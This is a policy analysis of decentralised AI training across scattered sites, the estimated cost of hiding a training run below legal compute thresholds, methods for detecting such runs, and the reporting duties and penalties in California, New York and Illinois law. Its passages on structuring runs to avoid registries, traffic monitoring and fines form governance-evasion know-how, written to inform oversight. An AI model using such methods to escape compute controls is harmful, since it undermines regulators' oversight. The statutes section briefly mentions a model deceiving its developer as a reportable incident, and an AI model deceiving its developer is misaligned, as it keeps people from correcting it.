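Developers have trained larger models over slow links in experiments. Import AI (2025) reports on DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo whose developers pre-trained a 107-billion-parameter model over links of only 1 gigabit per second. They measured a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary training on the same links, with negligible loss of quality.

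Models with more parameters need faster links between sites as well as more FLOPs. Charles and colleagues simulated a 405-billion-parameter model, about the size that crosses the European threshold in the earlier example. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time while exchanging uncompressed updates every 100 steps, the sites would need links of about 34 gigabits per second. Compression like Covenant's would greatly reduce that, but nobody has published a test of it at that size.

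### Google DeepMind's version

In DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends the result back while the sites keep training. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site gets the current parameters when it returns.

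Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained across eight separate groups of chips matched ordinarily trained models on standard tests. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, a difference well within the noise. The team also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year. Ordinary training that can drop failed chips and continue did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the new method. The simulation covered only the failures, and the real experiments used thousands of chips.

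Training can suffer when the sites run at different speeds. In one experiment, the team mixed two generations of Google's chips and set the central program to proceed as soon as a single site had reported. No chip sat idle, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Letting the program wait briefly for slower sites brought the score back to 37.0%. A startup that rents whatever chips it can find in different places would face the same problem and need similar tuning.

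*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Google is interested in the method because it has spare chips in many places and its new chips do not arrive everywhere at once. Combining old and new chips in distant buildings lets it make fuller use of the hardware it already owns.

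### How far the runs are from the thresholds

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, against about fivefold a year for the largest models. In December 2025 the biggest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up with the largest models in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks will gather enough chips to do so this decade.

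| Run | Who ran it | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the chips were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect and 30 donors | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Three continents |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Spread over the internet |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | Prime Intellect | 106 billion | At most 5 × 10^24, after pre-training | One cluster |
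| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI and at least 70 participants | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | Spread over the internet |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5B model (2026) | Google DeepMind | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | Eight separate groups of chips |

(The figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B and the Google model come from the formula C = 6 × N × D. The limit for INTELLECT-3 assumes that its chips ran at peak speed for two months.)

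The runs of 2026 fall below the 20-fold annual growth trend. Extending that trend from INTELLECT-1 gives a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2026. Covenant-72B, which its developers call the largest collaborative run of its kind, used about one-seventh of that compute. This is roughly fivefold annual growth since INTELLECT-1, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that the very fast growth came partly from a tiny starting point.

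The gap to the frontier may be smaller than 1,000-fold, however, because Grok 4 is unusually large. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, while Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26. Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP and 1/20 of the European threshold. A collective could reach the European threshold around spring 2028 if its training compute grew fivefold a year, or in 2027 if it grew 20-fold. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, has already attracted volunteers on that scale, and its peak speed would deliver 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

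The internet runs were much smaller than a threshold-scale run, so they can't show whether a model of 10^26 FLOP would train well across many sites. They are even weaker evidence about whether such training could be kept secret, because Prime Intellect ran a public dashboard and thanked its donors by name, and Covenant AI coordinated its participants on a public blockchain. A secret developer would control every machine, so it would not have to guard against strangers sending bad updates. But it could not recruit help in public, and its suppliers might notice what it was doing.

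Kryś and colleagues suggest having cloud companies watch outgoing data. In Covenant-72B, a participant sent about 2 GB every 21 minutes, which is modest for a server with eight B200s. The volume alone would probably not stand out to a cloud company, although the regular rhythm might. Nobody has published a test in which a cloud company looked for such a pattern.

### Who has a reason to spread a run

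Large companies link sites mainly to get enough electricity. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, and utilities are wary of huge contracts with a single customer. In Epoch AI's illustration of a 10-gigawatt run, the fibre network joining the 23 sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The sites would exchange gradients after every step, as in ordinary training, so the model would lose no quality and the run would take at most 5% longer. But the links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses and to split a run only when no one site can supply the power.

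A startup would not need to split training across sites to get enough electricity. At DeepSeek-V3's training throughput per GPU, a run of 10^25 FLOP over sixteen weeks needs about 3,200 H100s. These draw roughly 3 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres can supply.

Collectives have to train across separate sites because their chips belong to people in different places. The startups that organise them also have a commercial interest in showing that decentralised training works, because they are trying to sell it.

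A startup's remaining lawful reasons to rent scattered clusters are price and availability. Splitting a run across eight sites rarely saves money. If the run needs 1.5 times the compute and the chips are idle 5.5% of the time, chips in small clusters must rent for about 37% less than chips in one large cluster to break even. At the median H100 price of $3.39 an hour, that means about $2.14, close to the cheapest offers on the market. With two sites, almost no quality is lost, so a discount of around 5% would cover the idle time.

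Chip availability is a better reason to split training across sites. During the shortage in spring 2026, a startup that could not get 3,200 chips in one place might have found two blocks of 1,600. The glut of servers that appeared in November weakens this reason too.

Prime Intellect is the best evidence of what a funded startup does, because it has trained both ways. It raised $130 million in July 2026 at a $1 billion valuation (Dina 2026, *AI money watch*). After INTELLECT-1 it trained *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning over an open global network. In reinforcement learning the model attempts many problems, and training favours the attempts that score well. Different machines can produce the attempts without communicating with each other, and each can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. In announcing INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect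 argued that this kind of training suits scattered chips better than pre-training does.

Yet Prime Intellect used a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, which it also trained by reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team skipped pre-training by starting from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes two months of work on 512 H200s joined by InfiniBand, the fast networking that large clusters use. Renting H100s for that many chip-hours would cost about $2.5 million at the median price.

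The company gives no explicit reason for the switch, but several are plausible. A cluster of 512 chips is small enough to rent in one place, and updates to a model of 106 billion parameters travel faster over InfiniBand than over the internet. The company also trained INTELLECT-3 on the software and infrastructure it offers customers, most of whom presumably rent a cluster and want training to work on it.

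Prime Intellect usually seems to combine the two approaches. Nebius, one of its cloud suppliers, says in *Prime Intellect* that the company runs copies of a model on every cluster it can access, including capacity it has not reserved in advance. It then collects the copies' attempts and does the training in one place. The scattered rented chips therefore handle the part of the work that hardly needs a network, which saves money without the quality loss of DiLoCo. This also puts much of a model's compute outside the main cluster, so an inspector who counted only that cluster's chips would miss it. Epoch AI reports that the scattered machines for INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training.

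Other startups can now rent the same way. *prime intellect*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, describes a marketplace where customers compare and rent chips from many cloud companies, while Prime Intellect handles setup and billing. This would make it easier to split a run among ten suppliers, but Prime Intellect would then have a record of the whole order.

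## Cost models of unreported training: which developers would gain

A startup could hide a training run by renting or buying chips in many small lots, but training this way is inefficient. At today's thresholds, the startup would spend several times as much on hardware to get a model it could have trained openly without reaching the threshold. Hiding would make sense only if governments banned large runs, and then a startup with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars could do it surprisingly well.

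### Three views of the risk

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that a rule based on compute gives anyone who wants to avoid it "precise instructions" for doing so. He was discussing a proposed American rule that would make data centres check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a large model. A developer could split its run into chunks, perhaps only three or four, and keep each one below the level at which a data centre has to check. Ball did not worry much about OpenAI or the other leading companies doing this, but he did worry about "some other actor", whom he did not identify.

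He also doubted the idea would work in practice, because nobody knew whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or use different kinds of chip. Both have since worked at small scale, the first in INTELLECT-1 and the second in Google DeepMind's experiments.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* took a calmer view in 2025. Compute policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even by spreading the training over many buildings. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record what their customers use, and sharing those records would reveal a run split among several providers. Anyone who secretly built many small sites would also need a great deal of fibre-optic cable to connect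 them, and construction on that scale is hard to hide. Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion.

This argument is sound for the largest models, but the legal thresholds are now well below that scale. Far more than a dozen companies can buy or rent the roughly 3,200 H100s needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The cable also matters less because low-communication methods work without it. Transformer did warn that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make runs harder to track.

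Kryś and colleagues take a middle position. They call compute structuring "significantly more feasible than before" and complain that work on customer identity checks is moving too slowly to prevent it, though they are unsure anyone will try it. They also expect the richest companies to stay ahead, because low-communication training changes how a developer connects its chips but not how many it needs, and hyperscalers can adopt any useful technique that smaller rivals invent.

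Nobody in this exchange put a price on hiding a run, and the price largely determines who would bother.

### The simulated evader

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated the price of unreported training in 2026 with a simulator based on published training experiments. He assumes that the evader buys its chips, has about two years to finish, and keeps every site within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty. The sites communicate over a 100-megabit connection, like those in many homes. The authorities actively search for them using satellite images, electricity and water records, internet traffic and physical inspections.

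The two-year limit comes from a simple argument. If chips, methods and budgets all improve quickly, a developer who starts a very long run will be overtaken by someone who starts later with better tools. The longest sensible run is therefore

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow all three, to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives 740 days.

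The simulator then discounts the work that the chips do:

worth of the run = operations performed × η × χ.

The first factor, η, covers the losses from training at separate sites. The second, χ, covers the loss from training a fairly small model for far too long, which the evader does because a small site lacks the memory to hold a larger one. A developer with one large cluster would use the same compute to train a bigger and better model.

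For the run that Rahman puts at 10^25 FLOP, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 gives 10^25, the equivalent amount of training at one site. Multiplying that by a χ of about 0.63 gives roughly 6.4 × 10^24, the amount of well-planned, ordinary training that would produce an equally good model.

### The cost premium

The hidden run at 10^25 FLOP needs $31 million of hardware, and the one at 10^26 needs $3.8 billion. To find the premium, these have to be compared with a single site that uses the same prices and the same two years. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 740 days requires

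10^26 ÷ (740 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

which is about 2,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000 and multiplies by 1.64 for the server around it and by 1.23 for the rest of the cluster. Each chip therefore costs about $50,000 installed, and the single site costs about $100 million.

| One-site equivalent (FLOP) | Hardware, hidden | Hardware, one site | Cost premium | Operations performed when hidden | Worth in ordinary training (FLOP) |
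|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | 1.2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | $10 million | 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | $441 million | $38 million | 12 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 38 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

(The third row is the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The one-site costs, the premiums and the operations performed follow from Rahman's figures.)

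The premium grows from small to enormous as runs get larger. At the prices above, $3.8 billion buys about 75,000 H100s, which could perform nearly 4 × 10^27 operations in two years at 40% of peak. The hidden run performs only about a fifteenth of that, so most of the money pays for chips that sit idle, presumably while they wait for data to arrive over slow connections.

The last column weakens the case for evasion further. The $31 million run produces a model equivalent to one trained ordinarily with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. A startup could train an equally good model at one site, with about $6 million of hardware, without crossing any current threshold. The $3.8 billion run produces a model equivalent to one trained ordinarily with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but far below the American one. Training an equivalent model openly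 would take about $21 million of hardware.

A Llama-sized run would take 2.5 × 10^26 operations if hidden, which would make its developer a frontier developer in California because wasted operations also count towards the legal thresholds. The same run at one site would take less than 5 × 10^25 operations, so its developer would not qualify.

Rahman thinks his quality figure penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily. Many developers overtrain deliberately, because a small model is cheaper to run for customers. But nobody would choose the overtraining in the two largest hidden runs, where the model gets 26 and 51 times the ideal amount of training for its size.

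These prices are probably too low for a startup today, because it could not spend two years on a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a competitor who started two years later would need only a ninth of the compute. Finishing in four and a half months would take more than five times as many chips as a two-year run, so a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would cost more than $165 million. Renting one cluster for an open run of that size costs about $27 million.

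### How firm the numbers are

The simulation takes its main efficiency figures from experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters, with at most 16 copies training at once. Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. He is confident that a hidden run could cross the thresholds, but much less sure of the exact figures at 10^26 FLOP and above. A single more cautious assumption, about how much is lost when one model is divided among several sites, cuts the value of a 2,000-site run by almost half.

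Some of Rahman's assumptions favour the evader. He supposes that it has tens of trillions of words' worth of good training data, more than anyone has collected from the open web, and that every site sends its results on time. He also counts only hardware, so the evader would have to pay for rent, electricity and staff at all the sites as well.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives a lower estimate than Rahman's model, about twice the compute for a few dozen sites rather than 2.7 times. The difference is modest given how little data supports either estimate. Both suggest that a determined developer with money could afford the extra compute for training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP.

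### If larger sites were allowed

Most of the premium comes from the 16-chip limit, which exists only in MIRI's draft treaty. Rahman notes that costs rise much less when sites can be larger. Epoch AI estimates that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times the compute of training at one. Over the same two years, matching a single-site run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 3,000 H100s, or 375 per site. At the same prices, the hardware would cost about $150 million, which a startup with a billion dollars could afford.

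No current law gives a developer a reason to do this, since none has a registration limit. The American executive order of 2023 came closest, but its reporting rule for clusters started at 10^20 operations per second, which is at least 50,000 H100s. The 2,000 chips for a two-year run at one site would have been far below that threshold.

The startups therefore have most to gain from a limit of a few hundred chips, which would make splitting a run both useful and cheap. With no limit they don't need to split a run, and with a limit of 16 chips they can't afford to split a very large one. A legislator might easily choose a limit of a few hundred, since it would spare universities and small businesses from registering.

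### Who could pay, and what they would get

The budgets of possible evaders differ by a factor of thousands. The table assumes the limit of 16 chips per site.

| Developer | Hidden run at 10^25 FLOP ($31 million) | Hidden run at 10^26 FLOP ($3.8 billion) | Reason to hide under today's laws | Reason to hide under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer collective | Possible if enough members bring chips | Out of reach for now | None, since it recruits in public | Strong for some members, but secrecy is very hard |
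| Startup with $100 million | About a third of its money | Impossible | Very weak | Strong |
| Startup with $1 billion | About 3% of its money | Impossible | Very weak | Strong |
| Hyperscaler | Trivial | Affordable | Almost none | Weak, since regulators already watch it |
| State | Trivial | Affordable | None, since the laws don't cover it | Strong, and it has other ways to hide |

A collective differs from the other developers because its members already own the chips. Epoch AI notes that a network paying its participants, as Bitcoin does, might gather a lot of computing power. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips would be enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But a collective has to advertise for members, and many of them would individually exceed the draft treaty's limit. For example, Covenant-72B required each participant to have eight B200s,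 which count as about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the limit.

A startup with $100 million, such as Noeri, could buy the hardware for the smaller hidden run but would still have to pay for the experiments that precede any final run. It could have trained the same model lawfully for a fifth of the price. A startup with $1 billion could afford the Llama-sized run, at $441 million, but would spend almost half its money on a model worth 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

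Hyperscalers and leading labs such as Anthropic could pay for any of these runs, but they have no use for thousands of tiny sites because they own or rent some of the world's largest data centres. Epoch AI does not expect frontier companies to train over the internet. Heim and Pilz's calm view seems right for these developers.

A treaty that banned runs above 10^24 FLOP would change the comparison, because the developer could no longer train the same model openly. The $1.6 million run would then be worth more than the legal maximum, and $31 million would buy a model worth about six times that maximum. Further spending brings smaller gains, since going from $441 million to $3.8 billion multiplies the cost by almost nine but the model's worth by less than two. As long as every site stays under the limit, a state therefore has only a modest advantage over a rich startup. But a state could ignore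 the limit, for instance by keeping a large cluster in a military facility and refusing to let foreign inspectors in. Barnett treats this as a serious problem for any agreement.

Rahman's results are much more alarming about a future with a ban than about the present. The startups near today's thresholds would be among the developers most likely to evade a ban, because they would have enough money to do it and no lawful way to get the same model. Evading reporting rules would cost them millions and save them only some paperwork.

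### What compliance costs by comparison

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, estimates what a developer would spend to meet the strictest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation. For a model of 10^25 FLOP, the cost was about €1 million, or 0.42% of an investment of €234 million. This includes five extra staff working on internal evaluations for four months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality control system. For a model of 10^26 FLOP, the cost was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment.

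The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate a low cost of compliance. But it assumed high salaries and a failed first evaluation, and even if the true cost were five times its estimate, complying would still cost well below the extra $21 million needed to hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, the extra cost of hiding a run is more than 2,000 times the estimated cost of complying.

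Reporting alone costs even less. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to require developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to answer questions every quarter, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025), an economic policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, divides this among the 15 companies the department thought might be covered and gets 333 hours each. Trade groups said the department's estimate was far too low. The highest outside estimate Rinehart quotes, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, is $815,500 a year.

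The fines are also small. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a maximum of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Spending $3.8 billion to avoid fines of that size would make little financial sense. A developer that did not report a run at a single site would save only the cost of complying, and would risk a fine of about the same size.

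*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes judging safeguards against companies and well-funded private groups by whether evasion costs them more than compliance. By that standard, today's rules work well against developers who split a training run but much worse against those who don't report one, because regulators rely on what developers declare.

### Detection routes that money does not remove

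A developer that can afford the hardware for an unreported training run still has to keep that hardware secret, and each extra site makes this harder. Rahman describes the main ways to detect such a run and rates several as more effective against private developers than against states.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and every sale or disposal. It would especially hinder split runs, which need more chips for the same result. New chips are easy to register, Barnett explains, because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Chips already in circulation are much harder to find, and smuggled ones may leave no trace in financial or supply records. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If a registry missed 1% of them, the 157,000 missing chips would be enough for two hidden runs at 10^26 FLOP. A run at 10^25 FLOP needs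 only about 600 H100-equivalents, so a registry could easily miss it.

Rahman recommends registering any cluster that has more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. An evader would then have to train a smaller model or divide the model among sites. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden run at 10^25 FLOP by about 50% and require five times as many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, gives a higher figure, with the cost nearly doubling. In either case, a startup with $100 million could still pay, but it would have many more sites to hide.

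A private company can't buy $3.8 billion of chips without banks, suppliers and shareholders noticing. But AI startups routinely spend $31 million on computing, so an auditor would see nothing odd in a chip purchase of that size. Investigators would have to ask where the chips went, and they would probably do so only if they already suspected something.

Every site needs people to install and repair its machines, and any of them might report the developer. Rahman proposes rewarding those who do, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. A startup of forty people could not run thousands of sites without hiring outsiders, but it might manage a few dozen, so relying on informants also works best against the largest runs.

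Inspectors could visit suspect sites at short notice, as American and Russian teams did at each other's nuclear facilities. One discovery could expose the rest of the network, but some newer training methods continue when a site drops out, so Rahman wants inspectors to visit several sites at once.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could spot a split run from its data traffic. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud companies probably could. The companies would record the computation, speed and data exchange of each customer's jobs, and add up jobs that run one after another or exchange a lot of data. If the total passed a threshold, an inspector would look more closely. Customers couldn't lower the figures by disguising a job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the real activity. The method fails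 only if the parts of a run need almost no data from each other.

Rahman, by contrast, rates internet monitoring as very weak. The two judgements are compatible because he assumes the evader owns its chips, so investigators can see only the traffic leaving each site. Seferis and Fist assume rented chips, which the cloud company can observe directly.

Their plan covers smaller developers less well, because it relies on fewer than ten cloud companies being able to host a frontier run, and many more can supply the few thousand chips needed for 10^25 FLOP. It also needs those companies to share records with one another or with a regulator, which they so far do only partly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that automatic tools for recognising training jobs have reached 95% accuracy with cooperative customers, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to fool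 them. MIRI researchers have since built a tool that identifies training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how to extend it to disguised jobs.

### What the price cannot show about motive

Rahman models a developer that has already decided to hide its training run. The simulator estimates what the run would cost, but not whether a real company would want to pay that much. Rahman calls the current costs "economically unpalatable" and thinks developers might accept them if regulation began to hold them back. MIRI describes the same costs as "unappealing, but not prohibitive". These are guesses about what developers want, and a better simulator would not settle them.

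A startup has reasons to care less about secrecy than the simulated evader does. It needs to show its model to customers and future investors, and a strong model from a company that declared no training run would raise questions. It might still want to hide a run for reasons largely unrelated to cost, such as keeping its methods from competitors or avoiding a delay, but the simulation can't be used to weigh those.

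Wealthy individuals are harder to predict because they have no next funding round to worry about and may not need to sell anything. Jed McCaleb spent more on chips in 2023 than the $441 million cost of the Llama-sized run, and then offered the chips for rent.

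## Statutes: what a startup above the threshold must report and what it risks

A startup that hides a training run spends millions of dollars to avoid a set of rules. Suppose a San Francisco company has raised $1 billion, has no revenue and has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold. At the price estimated earlier, it paid about $540 million to rent the chips. It has to publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious accidents. If it does neither, California cannot fine it under its frontier AI law, and New York and Illinois will not be able to either when their laws take effect in January. The European Union could fine it up to €15 million, and the US government could perhaps force it to withdraw the model.

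### What California requires

California's law, SB 53, makes the startup a frontier developer on the day it begins the run, because it intends to go past 10^26 FLOP. Nothing else happens that day. The startup does not have to register, notify anyone or declare how much compute it plans to use. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer has four kinds of duty, whatever its revenue:

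- On or before the day it releases a model, it publishes a transparency report with seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.
- It reports any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
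- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.
- It may not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers or violations, and it has to tell them their rights.

The seven items don't include training compute. The startup could publish a complete one-page report without revealing how many FLOP it used or where the chips were, even if it had spread the run over ten cities. The threshold determines who has to report, but regulators can't check from the report whether a developer crossed it.

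The incident rule is also narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts as critical if such a risk materialises, if someone is hurt or killed because thieves took the model's weights (its trained parameters) or because the developer lost control of it, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a thief copied a startup's entire model, probably the most likely disaster for a company with few security staff, the startup would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt or killed as a result.

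A large frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million, must do much more. It must publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. It must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, and every three months it must normally send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

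### The missing penalty

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The example startup must also avoid three of these four violations, but the section doesn't provide a fine for a developer of its size.

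Limiting the fine to large developers may have been deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that the bill's author made to satisfy opponents. The changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and gave developers below the threshold a simpler report. The limit on who can be fined isn't on the list. It could also be left over from an earlier version, since the bill's official title is still "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

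The startup can still face lawsuits from its own staff. SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer, and an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an immediate order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, such as a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A small company that kept few records of why it let someone go would struggle to meet that standard.

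But these rules protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A company of forty people might have one such employee or none. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group, and the Assembly committee's list of changes includes the removal of contractors. Contractors are the most likely to notice a training run spread over many sites.

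An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers more people. It protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of state or federal law, and SB 53 preserves that right for staff outside the safety team. Section 1102.5 would therefore protect an engineer who told the attorney general that the startup had released a model without a transparency report, even though the startup would face no SB 53 fine for the missing report.

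California's Unfair Competition Law may fill part of the gap in penalties. It prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so the attorney general can treat a breach of another statute as a breach of this one, ask a court to order the company to comply, and seek up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. The startup would argue that the legislature chose to exempt it from penalties, and a court might agree. Even if the court disagreed, a single missing report would probably bring only a small fine. The court order would matter more, and it would require the startup to publish a page that costs almost nothing to write.

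### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois limit whom they can fine in the same way as California. From January 2027 the startup will have to publish the same seven items and avoid the same false statements, but it will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

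Large developers will also have to disclose their owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years, while a listed company must name only holders of 50% or more. New York requires a new statement every two years and Illinois every year, and both charge large developers for the cost of running the system. Disclosure might bother a rich backer who wants to stay anonymous more than a fine would. These requirements do not apply to a startup below the revenue threshold.

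Illinois also requires a yearly audit, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer becomes large, whichever is later. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and gets access to any records it reasonably needs. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, which applies to all its frontier models, so a good auditor might come across a model the developer had not declared. New York has no such rule, and California's legislature dropped one that would have started in 2030. The audit is the only measure in the three laws that gives an outsider regular access to a developer's records, but it does not cover small developers either.

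Fines in both states go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only a large frontier developer can incur them. The startup would probably also be exempt from the penalty of $1,000 a day that both laws set for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current ownership statement. Neither law defines a "large frontier model", but only large developers have to file the statement.

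Law firms' summaries can make the startup's position look simpler than it is. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois bill as applying to large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill also imposes duties on smaller ones, and its whistleblower rules protect safety staff at every frontier developer. A startup that relied on such a summary could break the law without knowing it.

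New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law protects any worker who reports a suspected violation of law, and since 2022 it has covered independent contractors too. A technician who helped build a hidden site would therefore probably have better protection in New York than in California. New York's new office can also make rules, and it may consider extra reporting requirements. The clause does not limit this power to large developers, so the office could perhaps ask startups for their compute figures without waiting for the legislature, though it could not fine those that refused.

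### Revenue, owners and unreleased models

The startup's duties change when its gross revenue for the previous calendar year passes the revenue threshold, so the change lags behind its growth. Suppose its monthly revenue rose steadily from $6 million in January to $75 million in December. Its revenue for the year would be about $490 million, below the threshold, even though investors would by then call it a $900 million business. It would not become a large frontier developer until the following year had ended. A company can therefore remain exempt from the large developer's duties while it signs up most of its customers.

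A startup with no revenue could also count as large from its first day, because the affiliate rule includes the revenue of other companies under the same control. If the owner of a large supermarket chain set up an AI company, it would have to publish a full safety framework for its first frontier model, while a startup with the same model and more money but no controlling investor would not.

None of the three laws defines "control". A majority stake surely counts and a small one usually does not, but the case of a founder with 30% of the shares and a decisive vote on the board is arguable. An owner who wanted to avoid the heavier duties could hold a smaller stake or share the company with friends. New York and Illinois might treat friends who act in concert as one person, but investigators would have to prove that they did. The legal fees would be a tiny fraction of the extra $270 million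 it would cost to train the example model across eight sites. A rich individual who wants to escape the state laws therefore has more reason to divide ownership of the company than to divide the training run among sites.

The startup does not have to publish a transparency report unless it makes its model available to a third party, and letting an outside tester use it does not count. This could matter for Mirendil and Discovery Loop, which might prefer to keep a strong model for their own research. A large developer that did this would still have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, while the startup would only have to report critical incidents, avoid false statements and respect its safety staff's rights.

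A startup could also stay outside the laws by building on somebody else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The rule is less clear for a startup that trains such a model further. A model's compute count includes both its original training and later changes, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A startup that added 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would therefore probably not be a frontier developer, even though the resulting model would count as a frontier model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 this way, at a much smaller scale.

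### The European Union

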